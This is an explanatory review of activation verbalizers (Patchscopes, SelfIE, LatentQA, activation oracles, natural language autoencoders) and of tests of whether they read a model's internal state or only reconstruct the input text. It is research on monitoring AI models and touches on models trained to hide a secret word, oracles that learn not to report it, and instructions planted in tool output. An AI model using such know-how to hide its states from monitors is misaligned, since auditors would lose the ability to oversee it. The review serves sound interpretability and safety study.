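# Testing whether activation verbalizers read internal states rather than the input text

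## What is an activation verbalizer, and how could it answer without reading the model's state?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in a language model's internal numbers and writes sentences about them. The first ones appeared in early 2024, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of them. People build them because nobody can read a model's internal numbers directly, and the text a model writes may leave out things that matter, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it. A tool that put the numbers into English would let an auditor check for such omissions. But a verbalizer can write a fluent, correct sentence without having picked up anything the model worked out. It may have recovered the prompt from the numbers and drawn its own conclusions, or it may have already known the answer.

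### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a small neural network (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) processes the result. Neither step overwrites what was there before. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

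$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \hat{h}^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell})$$

The running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it, so traces of the original token can survive into late layers. Attention draws on earlier positions, so the activation at the end of a sentence also carries a lot of information about the words before it. The same vector holds whatever the model has worked out, such as a fact it recalled from training or a guess about who is writing. Nothing in the vector marks which information came from the text and which the model added.

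The target model is the model under study. The verbalizer is a model that receives the target model's activations and writes about them. In most of this work, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model.

### How the verbalizers work

The simplest designs need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a prompt and saves one activation, converting it if the verbalizer is a different model. It then runs the verbalizer on a second prompt containing a placeholder, replaces the activation at the placeholder with the saved one, which is called patching, and lets the verbalizer continue the text. The second prompt determines the kind of output. It can be a string of tokens each followed by a copy of itself, which prompts the verbalizer to name the token the vector represents, or an open request such as "Tell me facts about X", with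 the vector standing in for X. Given activations from successively later layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the verbalizer described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

SelfIE, from the same year, works in almost the same way. Its prompt asks the model to repeat or summarize a message, with the vector in place of the message. With LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Chen et al. inserted the same vector into five placeholder positions at layer 3 and had the model continue from the words "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

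Both groups noticed that the verbalizer contributes material of its own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that computation after the patch can add information, so a correct output does not guarantee that the vector held all of it. The SelfIE authors give the example of an activation that comes out as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Did the vector contain the whole sentence, or only the mountain, with the rest following out of habit? They score each output word $t_i$ by how much the vector $h$ raised its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words already written:

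$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

A word with a score near zero would probably have appeared anyway.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) say in *LatentQA* (first version December 2024) that untrained methods are brittle because vectors from the middle of a model look rather different from the token vectors a model normally starts with. LatentQA is their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, fine-tunes the verbalizer on examples. They create each example by putting an instruction in front of an ordinary prompt, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The target model answers in character ("It be blue, matey"), and OpenAI's o1-preview writes questions and answers about the behavior, such as how the assistant will speak (like a pirate). They then take activations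 from layer 15 of the target model, patch them into the start of a copy, and train the copy to give the written answer. Their dataset has 16,732 such examples, covering personas, goals, and facts stated in the prompt.

An activation oracle extends this recipe to a much wider range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the verbalizer a line such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the second layer of the verbalizer they add each target activation $v$ to the vector $h$ already at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

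$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling lets one oracle handle activations from different layers without separate calibration. The method uses addition because replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

The training mixture has about a million examples in three parts. The first is the LatentQA data, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as questions about a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. The second is a set of seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. In the third, the oracle gets activations from a run of one to twenty tokens and must produce up to twenty tokens that came before or after. This task can use any text because it needs no human labels. Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. An oracle for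 Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, took ten hours on one H100 GPU.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do away with the question. They come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor, which begins as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one where the activation came from, sees only those passages and must output the original vector. Training pushes both to shrink the squared error

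$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor.

Training fails if it starts from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation in that position and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 read each snippet and describe what a language model would be attending to there. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. After the warm start, training no longer uses Claude's descriptions. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the verbalizer for any text that leads to a close reconstruction, with a penalty that discourages drift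 into gibberish.

### The verbalizer never sees the prompt

In every design above, the verbalizer receives its own instructions and one or more vectors, but not the text that the target model processed. It can therefore "read the text", as discussions of verbalizers often put it, only by reconstructing that text from the activation.

A verbalizer could plausibly recover the input text from an activation, since the activation is computed from that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained separate models to reconstruct the input from activations. These models recovered short inputs with high fidelity when given the activations at every position of a layer, and did less well when given a single activation. Verbalization methods differ in how many activations they use. Latent Interpretation Tuning uses the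 activations of a whole stretch of text, and activation oracles often use many positions too. Patchscopes, SelfIE and NLAs work from a single vector, which makes the full text harder to recover but often still contains enough for the gist.

Text inversion means recovering the input text from an activation and answering from that text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that a verbalizer working this way could match the score of a hypothetical true oracle. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this possibility the usual objection to every method of this type. A verbalizer that inverts text depends completely on the activation, which it uses as a damaged copy of the prompt, so that paper's description of text inversion as answering "without using the activation at all" can't be literally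 right.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives an example from mathematical reasoning. A target model writes something about modular arithmetic while solving a problem and is about to change its approach. The oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. It may have found uncertainty in the activation, or it may have found the words "modular arithmetic" and guessed the uncertainty, because one would expect it of someone about to change approach.

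### Where does Alice come from?

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the country of origin of a person called Alice. Suppose the prompt is "Alice, who grew up in Lyon, is writing to her sister." A researcher runs the target model on it, saves the activations, and asks the verbalizer which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer correctly answers "France", but the answer alone doesn't show how the verbalizer reached it.

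The target model may have connected Lyon with France while processing the sentence, so that the activation represents Alice as French. The verbalizer may then have read this from the activation, which is what builders of verbalizers hope happens.

It's also possible that the activation encodes little more than the input words. The verbalizer could then recover "grew up in Lyon" and infer "France" on its own, whether or not the target model made that inference. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work raises the same concern with the example of an Irish user. The target model may represent several clues about the user without combining them, while an oracle trained to guess demographics infers that the user is Irish and reports a belief the target model does not have.

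The answer may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. If both models saw Alice's biography in training, the verbalizer can answer "France" from her name in the question, even if the activation is random noise. This happens in practice. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the paper that followed the post on modular arithmetic, notes that an oracle "can sometimes answer from its own weights". Such answers are hard to spot because the verbalizer usually begins as a copy of the target model, so their knowledge largely agrees and the answer will tend to be true of the target model as well.

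A verbalizer can also combine these routes. In the bad case that Li and colleagues illustrate, it recovers the input text from the activation and then answers using information about Alice stored in its own weights. The same can happen with a Patchscopes prompt like "The capital of X is", because the vector only has to identify the country and the verbalizer can fill in the city.

Removing the activation and asking the question again is a reasonable way to check whether the verbalizer is answering from its own knowledge. If it still answers "France", it didn't need the activation. SelfIE's relevancy score applies a similar subtraction word by word. Neither method can rule out text inversion, in which the verbalizer rebuilds the input text from the activation and answers from that. Without the activation it can't rebuild the text, so the answer disappears whether the verbalizer was inverting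 text or reading the model's state.

A question that can't be answered from the text would help. Suppose the prompt no longer mentions Lyon, and only the target model has learned, from an invented biography, that Alice comes from Portugal. Her country is now privileged information, meaning a fact about the target model that its activations reveal but its visible text does not. Li and colleagues, who take the idea of privileged knowledge from the philosopher William Alston, use a somewhat stricter definition, under which information is privileged only if black-box access, such as prompting the model, would not reveal it either. Alice's country does not meet that definition if the target model would state it when asked.

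### What the training rewards

A verbalizer trained to report the target model's state could still recover the input text from the activations, but its training would somewhat discourage it from relying on that text. Most of the training tasks do not discourage that reliance.

Patchscopes and SelfIE require no additional training, but their prompts still tend to ask for the input text, for example by having the model repeat a token or summarize a message.

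Pan and colleagues already worried in LatentQA that their verbalizer would "cheat" by reading the instruction off the activations at the instruction's own tokens, so in part of the data they withhold those activations and supply only the ones from the prompt that follows. This blocks direct copying but still allows inversion, because attention carries traces of the instruction into the later activations, and the task would be unsolvable without those traces. A verbalizer that recovers "be a pirate" from them can infer that the model's goal is "to sail the Seven Seas" as easily as o1-preview, which had read the instruction when it wrote the reference answers. Bauer and colleagues are more critical of the dataset. They think the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, so the dataset encourages little beyond text inversion and may even teach guessing.

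Classification is similar, since whether a movie review is positive is a property of the review. Nearby-token prediction, which Jakkli and colleagues count as about 600,000 of the million examples, asks for preceding tokens half the time, and that half trains text inversion directly. Karvonen and colleagues kept the tokens to be predicted separate from the tokens that supplied the activations, which forces the oracle to use context stored in the vectors, but that context is still text. Predicting later tokens would be closer to reading a plan if the target model had written them, but the passages are mostly ordinary documents and chats that it did not write. Bauer and colleagues observe that someone who knows the earlier text can predict the continuation without knowing much about what the model is thinking.

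In the warm start for NLAs, the verbalizer learns to reproduce descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 writes without access to the activation. Claude reads the snippet and imagines how a language model would interpret it. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", it sensibly guesses that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the procedure "inevitably introduces unknown biases".

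In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward comes from the activation rather than from answers supplied by a reader of the text. Even so, a verbalizer can do fairly well by quoting the prompt, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's own layers and can partly recompute the original vector from the original words. Anthropic's researchers call this input inversion. They do see explanations that quote sentences from the context, but quotation does not dominate, and an explanation of under 500 tokens cannot hold a long prompt in full.

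Bauer and colleagues tried to change the incentive by changing the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310 on AObench, a set of tests they designed with text inversion in mind. This was the largest single gain in their recipe, which suggests that the old questions had been limiting oracles. However, they describe the overall improvement in capability as marginal.

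A verbalizer rewarded for text inversion may still be able to do other things. Recovering context from a vector may be a reasonable way to learn how activations encode things in general, and Karvonen and colleagues found that their mixture of tasks improved results even on secrets absent from the input text. However, an ideal reader of the text would have scored well on nearly all of the training.

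*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which predates these tools, calls this kind of reader a human simulator. It gives the answer a human would reach from the evidence a human can see. A direct translator instead reports what the model itself represents. The two give the same answer on any question where the human would be right.

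## What can an activation reveal that the text does not?

A language model takes in nothing but text while it runs. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the tokens so far determine every activation by plain arithmetic. Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$h_{t,\ell} = f_{t,\ell}(\theta, T_{\le t})$$

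where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $T_{\le t}$ for the text up to and including token $t$. Later words play no part because attention in these models looks only backward, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. Chance enters only when the model picks its next token, and that token then joins the visible text.

Anyone with the text and the model's weights could compute the activation, so anything the activation reveals beyond the text must come from the weights.

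### Getting the text back

The step from text to activations is also reversible, at least in principle. With the activations of all layers and positions this is easy, since the first layer does little more than look up a vector for each token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved something much stronger. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the final vector at the last token of prompt $s$, then with probability one over the random starting weights

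$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

and ordinary training preserves this. Their proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. The function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw never lands in it. They rule out "zero everywhere" by constructing weights that keep the two prompts apart. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no collision.

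A verbalizer may still fail to recover the prompt, because two vectors can differ in ways it never learned to detect. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers the prompt exactly, but it needs the target model's weights and the activations at every position of a layer. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then moves to the next position. They left open how to do this efficiently from a single vector, which is all an NLA usually gets.

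### What someone who knew the weights would learn

Comparing the text with the activation requires a measure of information. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, for instance whether the target model represents Alice as French. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures a reader's uncertainty at the start, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures what remains after the reader sees some evidence $X$. Their difference is the mutual information:

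$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The data-processing inequality limits what computation can add. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any function $c$ of the evidence:

$$I(Y; c(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

A summary of a letter can't contain more about the sender than the letter does. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) limits this principle to cases where no other source of information comes in along the way, a condition that matters for verbalizers. A summarizer who knows the sender, for example, could add many details that aren't in the letter.

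Now suppose the reader knows the weights, and write $h_{\le t}$ for the activations at all layers and positions up to $t$. The activations are a function of the text, so they can't hold more information about $Y$ than the text does. The text is also a function of the activations, since the reader can recover it from them, so it can't hold more than they do. That leaves only equality:

$$I(Y; h_{\le t} \mid \theta) = I(Y; T_{\le t} \mid \theta)$$

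Denamganaï showed that a reader who knew the weights would learn nothing from the activations that the text did not already determine. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had made a similar argument about grammar and BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). BERT produces a different set of vectors for each sentence, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. They wrote that, by this measure, looking for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical".

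For a reader who does not know the weights, $I(Y; h_{\le t})$ can exceed $I(Y; T_{\le t})$, because activations contain information about the weights, including changes made by fine-tuning.

No human knows the target model's weights in any useful sense, but a verbalizer that began as a copy of the target has similar weights. After recovering the prompt through text inversion, it could process that prompt much as the target did and reach the same conclusion. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If the monitor uses the model itself to predict the model's output, one of its two sources of error, a wrong picture of how the model behaves, disappears. A correct answer about an unmodified target is therefore weak evidence that such a verbalizer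 has read the target's state.

### Which facts does the transcript settle?

Denamganaï sorts descriptions that might be true of a model, which he calls accounts, by the information needed to establish them. The conversation alone is enough to establish some, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance". An activation establishes an account if the account is true of every run of any model that could have produced that activation. The widest class contains every account that is true of the whole computation. A single activation may not establish all of these, because later layers also use activations at earlier positions.

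His Definition 3.6 extends this to any evidence $X$ that a monitor might read. With $\pi$ for one run of a model (its weights, input and computation) and $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi)$ for all the accounts true of that run, the accounts that the evidence $x$ settles are

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

A monitor's evidence establishes only those accounts that are true of every run that would have given it the same evidence. If one model represents Alice as French, another represents her as Portuguese, and both produce the same transcript, then the transcript doesn't establish which nationality the model represents, but the activations may. A monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can beat one that reads only the transcript, but only where the activations help establish an account that the transcript alone does not. A monitor that reads only the activations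 can do worse than one that reads only the transcript, because a vector may not keep every detail in usable form.

A small change to a question can move it from one class to another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compare two tests that use multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option. In the test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the square marks either the right answer throughout or a wrong answer throughout, and the NLA's text should reveal which. Anyone who can answer the questions could work that out from the questions and the squares alone. Bazzani and Mossing instead put the square beside the right answer in thirty questions and beside a wrong answer in a final one, and look at cases where the model gets the final one wrong. They then remove the square and run the model again to find out whether it caused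 the error. Denamganaï similarly gets the labels for his hint experiment from a run without the hint.

### The transcript as a ceiling

For facts that the conversation does settle, Denamganaï's Proposition 3.7 puts the kinds of evidence in order. Let $Y$ be such a fact, $h$ the activation that the verbalizer receives, and $Z$ the text it writes. Then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T_{\le t}) = H(Y), \qquad I(Y;Z \mid T_{\le t}) = 0$$

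The equality with $H(Y)$ holds because the transcript leaves no uncertainty about $Y$. The activation can't provide more information about $Y$ than the transcript does, since no evidence can remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. (Denamganaï gets this step from the data-processing inequality and assumes that the weights are independent of the conversation, but the simpler argument doesn't need that assumption.) The verbalizer works only from $h$, so its text can't contain more information about $Y$ than $h$ does. A reader who has read the whole transcript can't learn anything more about $Y$ from $Z$.

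Anwar and colleagues connect information to accuracy. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading a model's written reasoning $Z$ as well as its prompt $X$. They prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

Denamganaï applies the argument to a verbalizer's text instead of written reasoning. When the right-hand side is zero, even the best possible reader gains nothing from the transcript. Tests on facts where this holds can still show that a verbalizer loses information. They can't show that it reads anything beyond the text, because perfectly recovering the input text from the activation would be enough for a perfect score.

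### Three ways to open a gap

To get cases where the model's internal state and the input text support different answers, an experimenter can change the model's weights, intervene on its activations, or choose inputs that a reader of the text gets wrong.

One way to test a verbalizer is to change the model's weights, which the text alone doesn't reveal. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, three copies of each base model each learned to hide a different word, and all three received the same user messages. A reader of those messages alone can't tell the copies apart, so it would name one of the two wrong words about twice as often as the right one. Text inversion can't produce the pattern in the NLA explanations, which named the right word at 21% of the positions in the user's message for one base model and 24% for another, and either wrong word at no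 more than 1.9% of all positions.

Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in the activations that has little to do with what the model is currently computing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) gave unrelated requests to models trained to hide a word. Simple classifiers could still identify the hidden word from the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva interpret this as a persistent trace of the training rather than a sign that the model was using the word.

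The formula at the start of this section no longer holds when researchers intervene on the activations, because the activation then depends on something besides the weights and the text. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether an NLA mentioned the added concept. Even someone who knew all the weights couldn't infer that concept from an unchanged prompt. But the text has to stay unchanged, because once the altered model starts writing about the concept, a text reader can find it too. Added vectors are also artificial, so a verbalizer could detect them well and still miss states that the model forms by itself.

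The remaining option works because the results above assume an ideal reader. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, but nobody can use them without a great deal of computation. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

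Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach, without evidence ($\varnothing$) or with $X$. Decrypting the messages increases the difference between these two losses, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reach the same conclusion for readers who have seen only limited data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games from little more than the rules, even though it gained almost no information by Shannon's measure.

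Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better when given an NLA's descriptions of a few of Qwen's own activations than when given the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the document alone. So the information was in the text, and the NLA made it easier for Qwen to use. That could be valuable to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the NLA did more than read the text well.

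Work on the related question of whether a model can introspect suggests how strong the competing text reader should be. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a verbalizer that outperformed only a small model or a hurried human would not pass.

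### One prompt, two models

Suppose two models process the earlier prompt about Alice, who grew up in Lyon, and the same verbalizer reports her country from each model's activations. Model A has no other information about her and infers France. Model B learned from an invented biography that she comes from Portugal. The verbalizer learned from a different biography that she comes from Norway.

| Target model | Answer from reading the state | Answer from reading the text | Answer from the verbalizer's own knowledge |
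|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which infers France | France | France | Norway |
| Model B, which learned Portugal | Portugal | France | Norway |

The test can distinguish between explanations only when they predict different answers. If the verbalizer answers "France" for model A, it isn't relying on its own biography of Alice, but it may have read either the state or the text. Only model B distinguishes all three sources. An answer of "Portugal" could still be a lucky guess, so the experimenter would want to test many such people and several target models, and see the answers change to match each model while the prompt stays the same.

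The verbalizer's own training matters as much as the target's. If the verbalizer had started as a copy of model A and learned no biography, its own knowledge plus the prompt would also lead to "France", and we could not tell where a wrong answer about model B came from. A copy of model B would be worse, because it could answer "Portugal" from memory.

An answer of "France" for model B is harder to interpret than "Portugal". The activation may not represent Alice's country at that layer and token, which the experimenter has to check separately, for instance with a probe. Even if the activation does represent the country, the verbalizer may have learned not to mention it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. Those oracles often became worse at naming that word, although probes could still find it inside the oracles.

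## Can a reader of the text alone do as well?

The simplest check for text inversion is a text-only baseline, a language model that gets the visible text and the same question as the verbalizer but no activations. If the baseline scores as high as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's score is no evidence that it found anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues ran this check on six fact-retrieval tasks that earlier papers had used as evidence that Patchscopes and LatentQA work. Each example pairs a subject with an object, such as the United States with the dollar. The target model processes a prompt about the subject, and the verbalizer has to name the object. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original prompt and the question as ordinary text, with no fine-tuning. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first twenty tokens.

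With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, the LatentQA method averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the baseline 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Patchscopes scored lowest even though Li and colleagues patched its vector into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and accepted a right answer from any of them, which gave it 32 attempts per vector with Llama. Its Llama average also changed with how they ran the code, rising to 0.49 when they ran it sequentially instead of in parallel on several GPUs.

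The tie at 0.64 leaves open whether the verbalizer was reading internal states or the input text, because these questions can be answered either way. A second copy of Llama that reads "United States" will recall the dollar just as the target model does. Li and colleagues' later PersonaQA experiments avoid this problem by giving the target model facts that the verbalizer lacks.

### Answering from a rebuilt prompt

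Li and colleagues also tested whether text recovered from activations was good enough to produce the same scores. A Llama trained on 8.8 million passages rebuilt the prompts from layer-15 activations, and a separate, ordinary Llama answered the questions from the rebuilt prompts. With the activations at every position, the rebuilt text scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. With a single activation, the best model scored only 13 and tended to preserve the structure of the sentence but miss the key words.

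The Llama results for the LatentQA method, which uses all positions, look like this:

| Task | Examples | Verbalizer | Reader of the original prompt | Reader of the rebuilt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Foods and countries | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
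| Maker of a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

A reader given the rebuilt prompt matched or beat the verbalizer on four of the six tasks but fell short by 0.08 on the two athlete tasks. The reader of the original prompt fell short by about as much, so poor rebuilding can't explain the gap. The athlete tasks contain two-thirds of all the examples. When tasks are weighted by size, the verbalizer leads the reader of the original prompt by about 0.71 to 0.66, so the tie comes partly from giving 36 questions about food the same weight as 1,344 about athletes.

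It's not clear why the verbalizer did better on athletes. Li and colleagues point out that an untrained Llama can ramble past the twenty-token limit, while a verbalizer answers directly. But they also fine-tuned a text reader on the LatentQA questions, which should have taught it to be brief, and it did even worse on athletes when given the rebuilt prompts (0.52 and 0.39). Perhaps the verbalizer picked up a sport that the target model had already recalled. If so, we would expect a similar advantage with Ministral, but there the verbalizer led by only 0.02 on positions and trailed by 0.05 on sports.

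With a single activation, answers from the rebuilt prompt matched or beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but did worse on athletes and stars. Most of Patchscopes' lead on those two tasks came from its 32 attempts. When limited to one source layer and one destination layer, Patchscopes scored at most 0.16 on any task, and the rebuilt prompt did better on nearly all of them.

So text inversion could produce most of these scores, but neither experiment examined the verbalizers' internals to determine whether they actually worked that way.

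### Why is the model about to backtrack?

Any copy of Llama can recall a currency, but explaining why a model is about to backtrack, writing "Wait" and changing course in the middle of a calculation, is harder. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda collected 2,000 passages of arithmetic reasoning by Qwen3-32B and selected instances of backtracking where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. They gave the activation oracle a few activations from around the point where the model backtracked, in one case only those for "-4006.", and asked what was wrong.

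About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turns.

That 5% is hard to interpret because the filter can err in both directions. It discards answers that the oracle did read from the target's state if the text also supported them, and it keeps lucky guesses and answers that a better reader of the text would have found. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives another reason for caution, since the oracle's correct answers after edits to the earlier reasoning mostly restated keywords close to the probed tokens.

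The same researchers tried two weaker baselines on 181 cases. A language model that saw only the probed tokens got none right, and one that also saw the user's prompt got 51. The oracle beat both, but this is much less impressive than it may seem. Nobody could explain a change of approach from a full stop and the word "Wait", but the activations at those two tokens carry information from the whole calculation before them. An oracle can therefore beat such a baseline by recovering words that the baseline never saw.

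The token-prediction test shows the size of this effect. When predicting the tokens that came next in the reasoning, the oracle scored 38% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and a model that saw the same short segment as text scored 30%. The oracle's lead was largest, at 45% to 19.5%, when the task was only to recover the tokens that came before the segment.

Bauer and colleagues replied that a few activations are not enough for a question whose answer may be spread over tens of tokens. They repeated the backtracking test on Qwen3-8B with the original oracle. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last activation, and 2.10 when it had the last fifty. The oracle matched the baseline, Qwen3-8B with the full text, at about twenty tokens and scored higher at fifty.

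This baseline had the full text, so the oracle's lead can't come from words the baseline didn't see. That makes this comparison better evidence than the one with the probed tokens alone. Still, 2.10 out of 5 is a low score, and under either explanation it should rise with the number of activations. A wider window gives the oracle more of the target's state, but it also makes the text far easier to rebuild, as the jump from 13 to 95 in Li and colleagues' BLEU scores shows. The oracle had also been trained to answer questions of this general kind, while the baseline was an off-the-shelf model.

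### The baseline needs training too

Bauer and colleagues tried to correct for this. They trained a model on the same objective as the oracle but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations, and it did about as well. They ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and say they are too unsure of it to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held up on every task, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, and it might help in auditing other models. But there would be little reason to prefer it to a text reader for monitoring.

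A larger experiment suggests that training matters a lot. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to judge whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Each monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on only after the conversation ends, so it works from the stored computations of the original run. It resembles an oracle with access to every layer and position, except that it answers yes or no instead of writing a description.

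For comparison, other monitors were trained on altered versions of the same conversation, run through the same model. One version paraphrased the input, another presented the exact words as a quoted transcript, and a third added a system prompt saying that the conversation was a replay. These monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run without receiving that run's computations.

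Oldfield and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Across four models, monitors given the original computations scored 0.96 to 0.98, and those given the quoted transcript scored 0.95 to 0.97. The original computations' largest advantage over the best alternative was 0.014. Without training, the same models scored 0.64 to 0.80. Nearly all of the 0.17 to 0.32 gap between the trained monitor and an untrained reader came from training, but a researcher who compared only those two might have credited it to the activations.

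The small advantage shows that the original run was mostly replaceable, not that its activations held little information, since the same weights could recompute most of that information from the quoted transcript. The original run mattered more for conversations where a paraphrase was enough to change the model's behavior. In those cases a reader has to know how the model handled the exact wording, so a test aimed at them is more likely to separate the two routes than an average over all conversations.

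The baseline reader's ability also matters. Bazzani and Mossing's comparison of Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.8 showed that the same document can look uninformative to a weak reader and informative to a strong one. They also cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Several methods that use activations, including NLAs, did no better than a reader of the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.

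### Questions meant to defeat a text reader

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a label derived from a model's activations can still be predictable from the input text. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a measurement taken from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and treated the model's success at predicting the group as introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. A related test used the strength of a model's belief in a fact when the prompt contradicts it. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 0.50 on Llama-3-70B, compared with the model's 0.46.

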